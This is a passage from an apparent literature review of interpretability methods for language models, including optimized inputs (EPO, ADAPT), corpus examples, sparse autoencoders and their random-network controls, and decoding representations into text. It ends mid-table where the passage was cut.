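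Their suggestion that BERT stores words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons is less clearly supported. When the method did not recover the target word from a group, they suppose that the group did not encode it. This treats both successes and failures as evidence about what a group encodes, so no outcome could count against the method. To avoid this circularity, they would need an independent way of choosing the groups.

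The researchers picked three of the more successful examples by hand. In one, the nearest words for "crowd" were "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences", and in another, those for "corresponding" included "correspond" and "corresponds". The words in each list share a meaning but mix singular with plural nouns, or adjectives with verbs, so the vectors seem to preserve topic better than grammatical form.

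### Evolutionary prompt optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, gave up on blends and free vectors and searched among real tokens. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), looks for text that activates a neuron strongly and also reads like ordinary language. It maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda\, c(t), \qquad c(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

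The cross-entropy $c(t)$ is the average surprise of a language model at each token given the tokens before it, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. The number $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. Take two texts that EPO found for the same neuron:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
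| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

With the smaller penalty the garbled text scores higher, and with the larger one the readable text does. Thompson and colleagues saw no way to choose the right $\lambda$ for a neuron in advance, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. The search runs like this:

1. Start with a population of eight random texts, each 12 tokens long.
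2. For each text, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the one-hot vectors. This estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much the score would change if that token were put there. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token, at a random position, with one of the promising ones.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their true scores. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest score. The same copy may be kept more than once.
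5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, restart: draw a random $\lambda$, keep only the text that scores best with it, and discard the rest.

As in AutoPrompt, the search uses the gradient only to find candidate replacements, then chooses between them by measuring the model's actual response. Every step produces real tokens, so the result doesn't have to be converted back into words. The search uses restarts because it easily gets stuck. For instance, if an important word consists of two tokens, replacing just one usually makes the text worse, even when replacing both would improve it. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and produces a set of texts ranging from fluent to garbled. These texts form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none of them beats another on both activation and fluency.

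### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied Pythia-12B, focusing on neuron 5 in layer 10. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds even more strongly to combinations such as "ie for example", which suggests that it adds up the evidence from several phrases. Hardly anyone would write such combinations, so a corpus search would be unlikely to find them. Among texts with a cross-entropy of about 4, which is typical of ordinary writing, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the most strongly activating passages in 500 million tokens of text.

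The phrases that activate this neuron belong to different parts of speech and two languages, but they all introduce an example or a case. This discourse function is more abstract than a topic, though it isn't a category such as "noun" or "subject". Of the neurons that Thompson and colleagues discuss, this neuron comes closest to something a grammar might describe.

These results come from 60 runs, each started from a different random text. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5. Nearly all the texts with activations above 5 contained a phrase to do with examples, but many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. A researcher who did only one run and reached 2.4 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about this neuron.

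For an unbiased impression, they also ran EPO once on each of six neurons that they had not selected for being interesting. All seven texts for neuron 2 in layer 12 contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", as in "has not escaped entirely un", where the obvious next token is "scathed". The neuron may respond to that idiom, to negation, or to words that begin with "un-", but we can't tell which because the texts are all variants of one another. Neuron 1,000 in layer 3 responded to "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:", and to "depending", and the researchers could not work out what these have in common.

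EPO can also maximize the score of a possible next token, as Poerner and colleagues did. Thompson and colleagues ran it twice for each of the words "dog", "AI" and "grand", and banned any text that contained the target word. In the results they print, every text that made the target the most likely next token ends in an article or a possessive, such as "startle your" before "dog", "everything an" before "AI" and "speaks during its" before "grand". The content words supply a topic, and the last word makes the target grammatical as the next word. These texts are clearer evidence of grammar than the texts optimized for any of the neurons, but they cover only three target words and concern the model's output, which minimal pairs test more directly.

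EPO loses its advantage over searching a corpus when its output must resemble ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO found higher activations when any text was allowed. When they accepted only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper limit for ordinary text of this length, the corpus search did slightly better. EPO is therefore most useful for finding out how a component reacts to unusual input, or for studying a few components without processing a large corpus.

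### From neurons to latents

Later work mostly applies these searches to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few active units from a large learned set. Each unit, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. Latents are easier targets than neurons because they are more likely to respond to a single recognizable thing, and researchers can check the optimized text against the corpus examples that come with each latent.

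In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) selected 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. They also extended EPO in two ways to help it when it gets stuck. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o is given the current texts and their scores every 50 rounds and writes new candidates. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activation and a few random ones, then uses a gap-filling model to rewrite the rest.

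The comparison for the 102 Gemma latents included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than the best corpus examples for 96.9% of the latents, and plain EPO did so for about 95%. GPT-4o on its own, given a description of each latent and its best corpus examples, usually produced texts that activated the latent less than those examples did. The differences between the versions of EPO are small. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60.0% of the latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the corresponding interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%.

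Some of these texts are only loosely fluent. Cross-entropy is a sound measure of fluency, since it agreed very well with five people's ratings of 80 sentences from another part of the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.94). But the upper limit of 9 is far above the 6 that Thompson and colleagues regarded as the edge of ordinary text. The limits are hard to compare exactly because the two studies used different models and text lengths, but the garbled text about "Longlowball" above has a cross-entropy of only 7.68 by Thompson and colleagues' measure.

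Two of the latents show what optimized text can add to corpus examples. The automatic description of one latent was misleading, and GPT-4o, which relied on it, failed to activate the latent strongly. The EPO texts narrowed the interpretation by showing that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". For another latent, the corpus examples were mainly about recent celebrities, but EPO reached higher activations with famous people from the past, which broadened the interpretation.

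Graham and colleagues list detectors for pronouns, for the negation of "should", and for questions beginning with "Why" as examples of the kinds of latent they had in mind. These would be good test cases for grammar, but the benchmark measures only activation strength and fluency. A text full of "she" might activate a pronoun latent as strongly as a text with ten different pronouns, but only the varied text would show a reader that the latent covers the whole class. EPO does not optimize for this kind of variety. In a related task, where the aim was to change the next word of a short story, EPO simply inserted the target word in 8 of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected.

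### What makes an optimized text interpretable

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, questioned whether fluency matters at all. They tested four search methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the core of EPO, without the fluency penalty or the population. BEAST uses no gradients and builds texts from left to right, adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the texts with the highest activation. The researchers' own method, ADAPT, starts much like BEAST but can also insert tokens in the middle. It then improves the texts by replacing single tokens, choosing the replacements half the time using the gradient and half the time from the model's predictions. ADAPT also divides its texts into three groups and selects from each separately, so that the search doesn't end up with ten versions of the same text.

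For each pair of methods, the table gives the percentage of latents on which the first reached a higher activation than the second:

| First method | Second method | First method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, GCG beats EPO on 63.2% of the latents, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Most of this difference comes from how the two studies compared the methods. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues discarded texts outside their range of cross-entropy, which removed most of what GCG produced. Cardoso and colleagues scored texts on activation alone. They also ran GCG on six texts independently and reported the best result, while EPO's search was spread across more and less fluent versions of similar texts.

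They also examined why these searches are so unreliable. The gradient was a poor guide to single replacements. Among the tokens GCG tried, those the gradient ranked lower improved the activation nearly as often as those it ranked higher, although the largest improvements came mostly from the top of the ranking. Chance also mattered, as runs of GCG from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the corpus maximum. The wide spread over 60 runs of EPO is therefore not peculiar to the "example" neuron, and Bäuerle and Wexler's isolated peak at "for" points to the same difficulty. If only one token in the vocabulary activates a latent strongly, the gradient at another token may not indicate which one it is.

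Texts that produce higher activation are useful only if people can interpret them. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no recognizable pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). The texts came from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and ADAPT. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

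For GCG, texts with higher activation tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). When a text activated the latent more strongly than the best corpus example, the raters could nearly always recognize the pattern, even if the text was gibberish. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. In a separate test on 50 mostly difficult latents, stronger penalties only made it harder to reach high activations. ADAPT's texts got significantly better ratings than GCG's.

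This is good evidence that adding a fluency penalty to GCG doesn't make its output easier to understand. Fluency may still matter, because ADAPT starts from tokens that the model considers likely and applies its own fluency penalty in later rounds, and either could have contributed to its better ratings. Before judging a text, the raters saw the corpus examples and the researchers' explanation of the latent. A high rating therefore means that the text fits a pattern they already had in mind, and someone with only the optimized text might not have found that pattern.

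The latents that Cardoso and colleagues describe also respond to words and topics. One responds to the Marvel films, one to magnets, one to words like "bit" and "little", and one to the token "syn" and its spelling variants. When they used ADAPT to activate the Marvel and magnet latents together, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet", which combines a Marvel hero's surname with the other topic. The 486 latents may well include some that respond to grammatical categories, since they were selected without regard to what they respond to. But neither activation nor the ratings distinguish a text that illustrates a grammatical category from one that repeats the category's most common member.

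All these methods require a person to describe the pattern in words. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes the label instead of the input. A second language model receives a candidate label and predicts which tokens in a text will activate the latent. Gradient descent then adjusts the label, represented as a set of weights over tokens, to make the predictions as accurate as possible. A good label has to cover everything that activates the latent, so the method should favour "pronoun" over "she" for a latent that responds to all pronouns. The paper illustrates the method with the label "Animal", which is a topic rather than a grammatical category.

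## Corpus examples and sparse autoencoder features

Most researchers who want to know what a neuron responds to run the model on a large corpus, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was highest, rather than optimizing text. Cardoso and colleagues, who developed ADAPT, describe this search as the standard approach. One pass through the corpus covers thousands of neurons, whereas an optimizer needs a separate run for each, and the search always returns real text. But when two things occur together in the corpus, it is hard to tell which one the neuron responds to, as Nguyen and colleagues illustrated with the bird on a branch.

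### One neuron, three interpretations

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the smaller BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the last layer's vector for the start marker and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

The Quora sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly all ask what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences open with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and report an event. In the top sentences from the novels, characters take things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these lists would suggest a clear interpretation, but the three have nothing obvious in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

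To find out how common it is, they had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
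| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the ten sentences that most activate a neuron is not evidence that the neuron functions as a unit in BERT.

The geometry of the vectors explains much of this. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, so each corpus occupies its own region of the space. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore often be neighbours that share a subject, whatever the direction represents. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

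Some directions did behave consistently. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted how often each common word occurred in each group. By chance, the count would rise or fall steadily across the groups for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It did so for 23% to 30% of pairs in single corpora, and for 1.9% in all four corpora at once, where chance would produce almost none. The words with steady trends for the most neurons include "can", "is", "are", "was" and "that", so BERT may encode some grammar along consistent directions that a list of top sentences would never reveal. However, grammatical words are also very frequent, which makes a steady trend easier to detect.

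Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may not be subject to the illusion, because each set of top examples came from at least two parts of a mixed corpus. But it studied neurons that promote one particular next token, which are an easy case, and left their weaker activations to future work.

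### More properties than neurons

Even with a perfect corpus, a neuron may not have a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, as Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A model has to represent far more properties than it has neurons, so it gives each property a direction of its own. With more directions than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, and each neuron ends up contributing to many of them. The arrangement works as long as only a few properties are present at any one token. If $f_j$ is the direction of property $j$ and $a_j$ its strength, then

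$$h = \sum_j a_j f_j,$$

where nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without any labels. Its encoder turns a representation $h$ into a much longer list of latent activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the representation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j + c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

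$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, the sparsity constraint, penalizes active latents, so most of them stay at zero. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations (TopK). Autoencoders usually have many times more latents than the representation has coordinates. The one that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained on Gemma 2 2B for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has 73,728 latents for 2,304 coordinates. Researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2023, with Bricken and colleagues' work and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but Barez and colleagues trace it to sparse coding research from the 1990s.

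Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three properties: plural along $(-1, 0)$, past tense along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and negation along $(0.6, -0.8)$. Each property has strength 2 when present. Suppose also that an autoencoder has found exactly these directions, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has no offsets. The representation of "keys" is $(-2, 0)$. The plural latent computes $(-1)(-2) + 0 \cdot 0 = 2$. The other two compute $0.6 \times (-2) = -1.2$, which ReLU turns into 0.

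| Word | Properties | Representation | Latents: plural, past, negation | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | plural | (−2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| walked | past | (1.2, 1.6) | 0, 2, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| not | negation | (1.2, −1.6) | 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, −1.6) | 0 |
| were | plural, past | (−0.8, 1.6) | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | (−0.32, 0.64) | 1.15 |
| weren't | all three | (0.4, 0) | 0, 0.24, 0.24 | (0.29, 0) | 0.01 |

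The first neuron has the value 1.2 for both "walked" and "not", so its top examples would mix past-tense verbs with negations, while the latents separate the two. When two properties are present, the right latents are active but too weak. When all three are present, the directions nearly cancel and the plural latent is inactive, even though the error is only 0.01.

An autoencoder can therefore have a small error without having found the right properties, and this also happens on a larger scale. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial representations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, every design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But one design, TopK, recovered only 43% of the directions, and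 the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If the same is true of real models, autoencoders should miss fewer grammatical properties than facts, because plurals appear in nearly every paragraph, while most people and places are rarely mentioned.

### How a latent gets its label

People can't read the top passages for tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have another language model read them and write a short description of each latent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to score these descriptions. In "detection", a language model receives the description and has to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to pick out those where the marked tokens are the ones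 that activate the latent. A description that helps the model with either task gets a high score.

Some labels describe latents in more grammatical terms than the evidence supports. In layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B, one latent's description mentions commas, hyphens, prepositions and determiners that separate words or phrases. But in its three top passages, the latent is active on "in JDK" (from a sentence about software), an unreadable symbol, and parts of a command that contains a file path.

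### Grammar shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues started from annotated grammar instead of automatic labels. They wanted to know whether a model represents a concept such as "plural" once for all languages or separately for each. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, with Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies.

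For each language and concept, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer to predict whether a sentence contains, say, a plural word. Each sentence was represented by the sum of its token vectors. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text. They then estimated how much each of the autoencoder's latents influenced each probe. This estimate is roughly the slope of the probe's output with respect to the latent's activation, multiplied by a change in that activation.

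The researchers kept the 32 most influential latents for each probe. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents in the two sets combined. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means that about 21 of the 32 latents were shared. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The two models gave similar results, so a balanced mixture of training languages does not seem necessary for a model to share representations of grammar across them.

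A latent that is active in nearly every sentence might influence any probe, so the overlap between different concepts is a useful comparison. This overlap averaged 13.9%. Only masculine gender and singular number had a notably high overlap, at 40.6%. Many languages express both in the same word, as in the French "il".

When Brinkmann and colleagues then deleted all the latents shared by at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as far, to 64%. The probes therefore depend mainly on a small set of latents shared by many languages.

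To test what the model itself uses, the researchers had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while fixing a single latent at a multiple of its normal maximum. This was often enough to turn a singular into a plural or the present into the past, usually without affecting the other concepts, but for some concepts one latent was not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model repeat itself endlessly. Some latents that strongly influenced a probe had much less effect on the translations.

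Deng, Wan and colleagues report in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders also find latents specific to one language. This is compatible with grammatical features being shared across languages, because a model that writes French needs to represent both "plural" and "French".

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, extended the search beyond a few inflections to morphology, syntax, meaning and language use in English and Chinese. They built pairs of sentences with and without a given linguistic feature and looked for latents that distinguish them. Passive sentences in a corpus may also differ from active ones in topic and style, but the sentences in a good pair differ in little besides the passive. Changing a sentence's grammar usually changes some of its words too, so researchers still have to distinguish a latent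 for English passives from one for the word "by".

### Known and unknown names

For facts, the best-known latents mark whether the model recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Gemma 2 by comparing names the model could recall facts about with names it could not. They found some latents that are active on known names and others that are active on unknown ones, across athletes, films, cities and songs. These latents indicate whether the model has facts to recall but do not contain the facts themselves.

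Strengthening an "unknown" latent made the chat version of the model refuse questions about known people, and strengthening a "known" latent made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, so chat training probably repurposed an existing signal. These latent directions also disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts from the name to the end of the question.

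The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because famous names tend to consist of common tokens and obscure names of rare ones, so a latent for rare tokens could separate the two groups for both athletes and films. Strengthening such a latent would not obviously cause a refusal, though a large change along a direction can have side effects, as Brinkmann and colleagues saw.

### Latents from random networks

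Heap and colleagues applied the random-model baseline to autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the normal version of each model, the version before any training, and two versions with weights redrawn at random, one of which kept the trained embeddings. In a further control, every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, so the vectors for "keys" in two different sentences were unrelated. They labelled and scored 100 latents for each autoencoder.

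In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks were nearly the same, and only the control with fresh vectors was close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who studied one-layer models, found that such scores separate the two.

The random networks' latents respond mostly to single tokens. One is active on "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. Another has a label about adjectives of size, but it is active only on "small" in all three of its top passages. A reader could easily mistake this label for a discovery about grammar or meaning, although the layers above the embeddings had learned nothing.

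Such latents are not surprising, because a random network still gives a token similar vectors each time it occurs. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix $M$ gives

$$M h = \sum_j a_j \,(M f_j),$$

which is the same sparse sum with different directions. An autoencoder can find these as easily as the originals. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserve sparse structure and may even add to it.

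Trained and random networks did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens, which the scores don't measure. The entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$ measures this spread, where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. It is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. Only trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A latent for plural nouns would need both properties.

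Heap and colleagues state that their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features. Their control shows only that a high average score doesn't establish that the autoencoder has found what the model learned. A claim about a single latent needs its own control. Brinkmann and colleagues' plural latent responds to unrelated words in many languages, and there is no reason to expect a fully random network to group those words together. But trained embeddings may already separate singular from plural, as Linzen and colleagues saw in their LSTM, and random layers would pass that distinction on. Repeating the search on a copy of Llama with trained embeddings and random layers would show how much of the grammar comes from the layers above the embeddings.

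In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks, and they recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Cardoso and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prefer optimized inputs, which cause the activation instead of merely occurring with it. Optimized inputs do avoid accidental correlations in a corpus, but they don't solve the problem of random networks, because neurons in those networks also have inputs that activate them most.

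### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training could change only the decoder and the activation thresholds. The table summarizes their results.

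| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted edit to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. Partly random autoencoders did this as well as ordinary ones, so success at editing a fact doesn't show that the autoencoder found the model's own direction for it.

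Calling these versions "random" understates how much they learned. Where the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and the automatic labels depend only on that. The limit of 0.8 also leaves room for learning. A direction within that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to its starting point, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random vector.

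These comparisons cast doubt on whether each latent is a unit of the language model itself, but not on whether the model represents the concepts, since it was fully trained in all of them. The instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of autoencoders raises the same doubt, because different random seeds lead to different latents. For a claim like the one about plurals, the relevant comparison would be to steer translations with the best latent from a partly random autoencoder. If that worked equally well, the model would still have a shared representation of number, but there would be no particular reason to identify it with the ordinary autoencoder's direction.

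## Text decoded from a representation

Optimized texts, corpus examples and latents all describe a component of a model by the inputs that activate it. Another method starts from a single representation and works backwards to the text. If many different sentences produce nearly the same vector, the vector encodes what those sentences have in common.

### Rebuilding a sentence from BERT's layers

Bäuerle and Wexler often failed to find inputs that strongly activate a single neuron, but they had more success when they used the same method to rebuild sentences. For each layer of BERT, they ran the model on a sentence and saved all its vectors at that layer. They then started from a random sentence of the same length and used gradient descent to find words whose vectors at that layer were as close as possible to the saved ones.

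The search most easily reconstructed the complete text from the early layers. In later layers, it soon lost "for", "and" and the commas, and put seemingly random words in their place. In some layers it replaced "duties" with "interests", "include" with "reflect" and "sites" with "venues". It recovered other words correctly from every layer. Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that the lost words matter little for the general meaning.

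Each of the three replacements has the same part of speech and number as the original word. These layers may encode grammatical class along with approximate meaning, but words with similar embeddings tend to share their grammar, so a search that ended near the right embedding would give the same result. The lost words, such as "for", could be missing either because the layer retains little about them or because the search got stuck. Putting "for" back and measuring the distance again would help to distinguish these explanations, because a much smaller distance would mean that the layer did encode the word.

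They then combined reconstruction with a probe. They collected sentences containing "he" or "she" and trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish them. In a new sentence, they moved only the vector for "he" or "she" along the probe's direction, then rebuilt the sentence from the edited layer. At layer 4, "her" elsewhere in the sentence became "his", which matches the shift. They had also hoped to detect bias, for instance through a change to the word "baseball", but found nothing that strong.

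Most interventions measure only the effect on the next word. Rebuilding the sentence can reveal side effects nobody thought to measure, such as a possessive that changes with its pronoun. However, Bäuerle and Wexler warn that none of their results were completely reproducible or predictable. The search also gets words wrong when the layer is unedited, so the change from "her" to "his" could be an ordinary error. Moving the pronoun's representation equally far in random directions would show how often the possessive changes by chance.

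### Sampling the inputs that fit

One reconstructed sentence can't show which of its words the representation required. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore collect many inputs for the same representation. If $f(x)$ is the representation that the model computes for an input $x$ at a chosen place, and $z$ is the one to be explained, they look for the set

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\},$$

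where $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ a threshold. With $\epsilon = 0$ the set would usually contain only the original input, since different inputs rarely give exactly the same vector. A larger threshold ignores information that barely changes the vector, which later layers would also find harder to use.

Nobody can try every possible text, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, the decoder, to produce the original text from its representation. To get varied samples, they add noise to the representation and make unlikely words more probable. They then run the original model on each sample and measure how far the sample's representation is from $z$. If the decoder makes a mistake, the sample falls outside the set.

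As an illustration with grammatical number, suppose we want to know what two attention heads contribute at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". The distances in this table are invented:

| Sampled text | Subject | Last noun | Distance, head A | Distance, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | singular | 0 | 0 |
| The letters from the lawyer | plural | singular | 0.04 | 0.06 |
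| The dogs near the gates | plural | plural | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| The key to the cabinet | singular | singular | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| The sailor on the ships | singular | plural | 0.88 | 0.85 |

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the texts that fit head A all have plural subjects, and their last noun can be singular or plural. Head A therefore seems to encode the number of the subject, which the model needs to choose "are". The texts that fit head B all end in a singular noun. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, "The dogs near the gates" no longer fits head A, and one might conclude that head A also encodes the last noun's number. Huang and colleagues adjusted $\epsilon$ until they could read coherent concepts from the samples. This is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but it favours tidy interpretations.

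The decoder may also miss some of the inputs that fit. In the example, every plural subject is a plural noun, so head A might only detect a plural noun near the start. "The sailor and the cook" also takes "are", though neither noun is plural. Running the model on this phrase would show whether it belongs in the set. Huang and colleagues tested their hypotheses with counterexamples of this kind, and in one case study they enumerated inputs to check that the decoder had not missed any group.

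The clearest case is a two-layer transformer trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Partway through the first layer, the letter to be counted was "g" in all the samples closest to the original, but it occurred three times in some and four times in others. By the end of that layer, it occurred three times in all of them. In the second layer, the count was still three, but the letter could be almost any other. A probe for the count might have succeeded at all three points without revealing that the model had largely discarded the letter's identity.

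The method also works on models trained on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues decoded 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their interpretations matched an earlier, much more laborious analysis for all but three heads. The largest model they tried had 1.5 billion parameters.

### Descriptions in plain language

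With InversionView, a person still has to notice what the samples share. Other methods have a language model describe the representation. *Patchscopes* (2024) provides a general framework for this. The researcher takes a representation from the target model, the one under study, and inserts it into a prompt for a describing model, which continues the text. The prompt might end with "The name of the city is". The describing model can be a copy of the target and needs no extra training.

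Others train the describing model for the job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the point where a representation came from. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each representation, followed by a question. If $h$ is the describing model's own vector at the placeholder and $v$ is the representation to be explained, the model continues with

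$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

so the inserted vector always has the same length as the one it joins.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It often guessed wrong, and it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

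### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A fluent answer can come from the representation or from what the describing model learned in training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, designed several tests to separate the two, starting with a standard benchmark of facts such as the currency of the United States. A describing model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the target model's representations. The ordinary Llama also scored 64% when given the input text and no representations. The researchers then trained another model to recover the text from the representations, and the ordinary Llama scored 64% on the recovered text too. The benchmark therefore can't show that the describing model got anything from the representations except the input text.

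For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, such as a country and a favourite food, and taught these facts to the target model. The prompts did not contain the attributes. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes, in percent.

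| Attributes | Which model knew them | Text only | Patchscopes | Fine-tuned describing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
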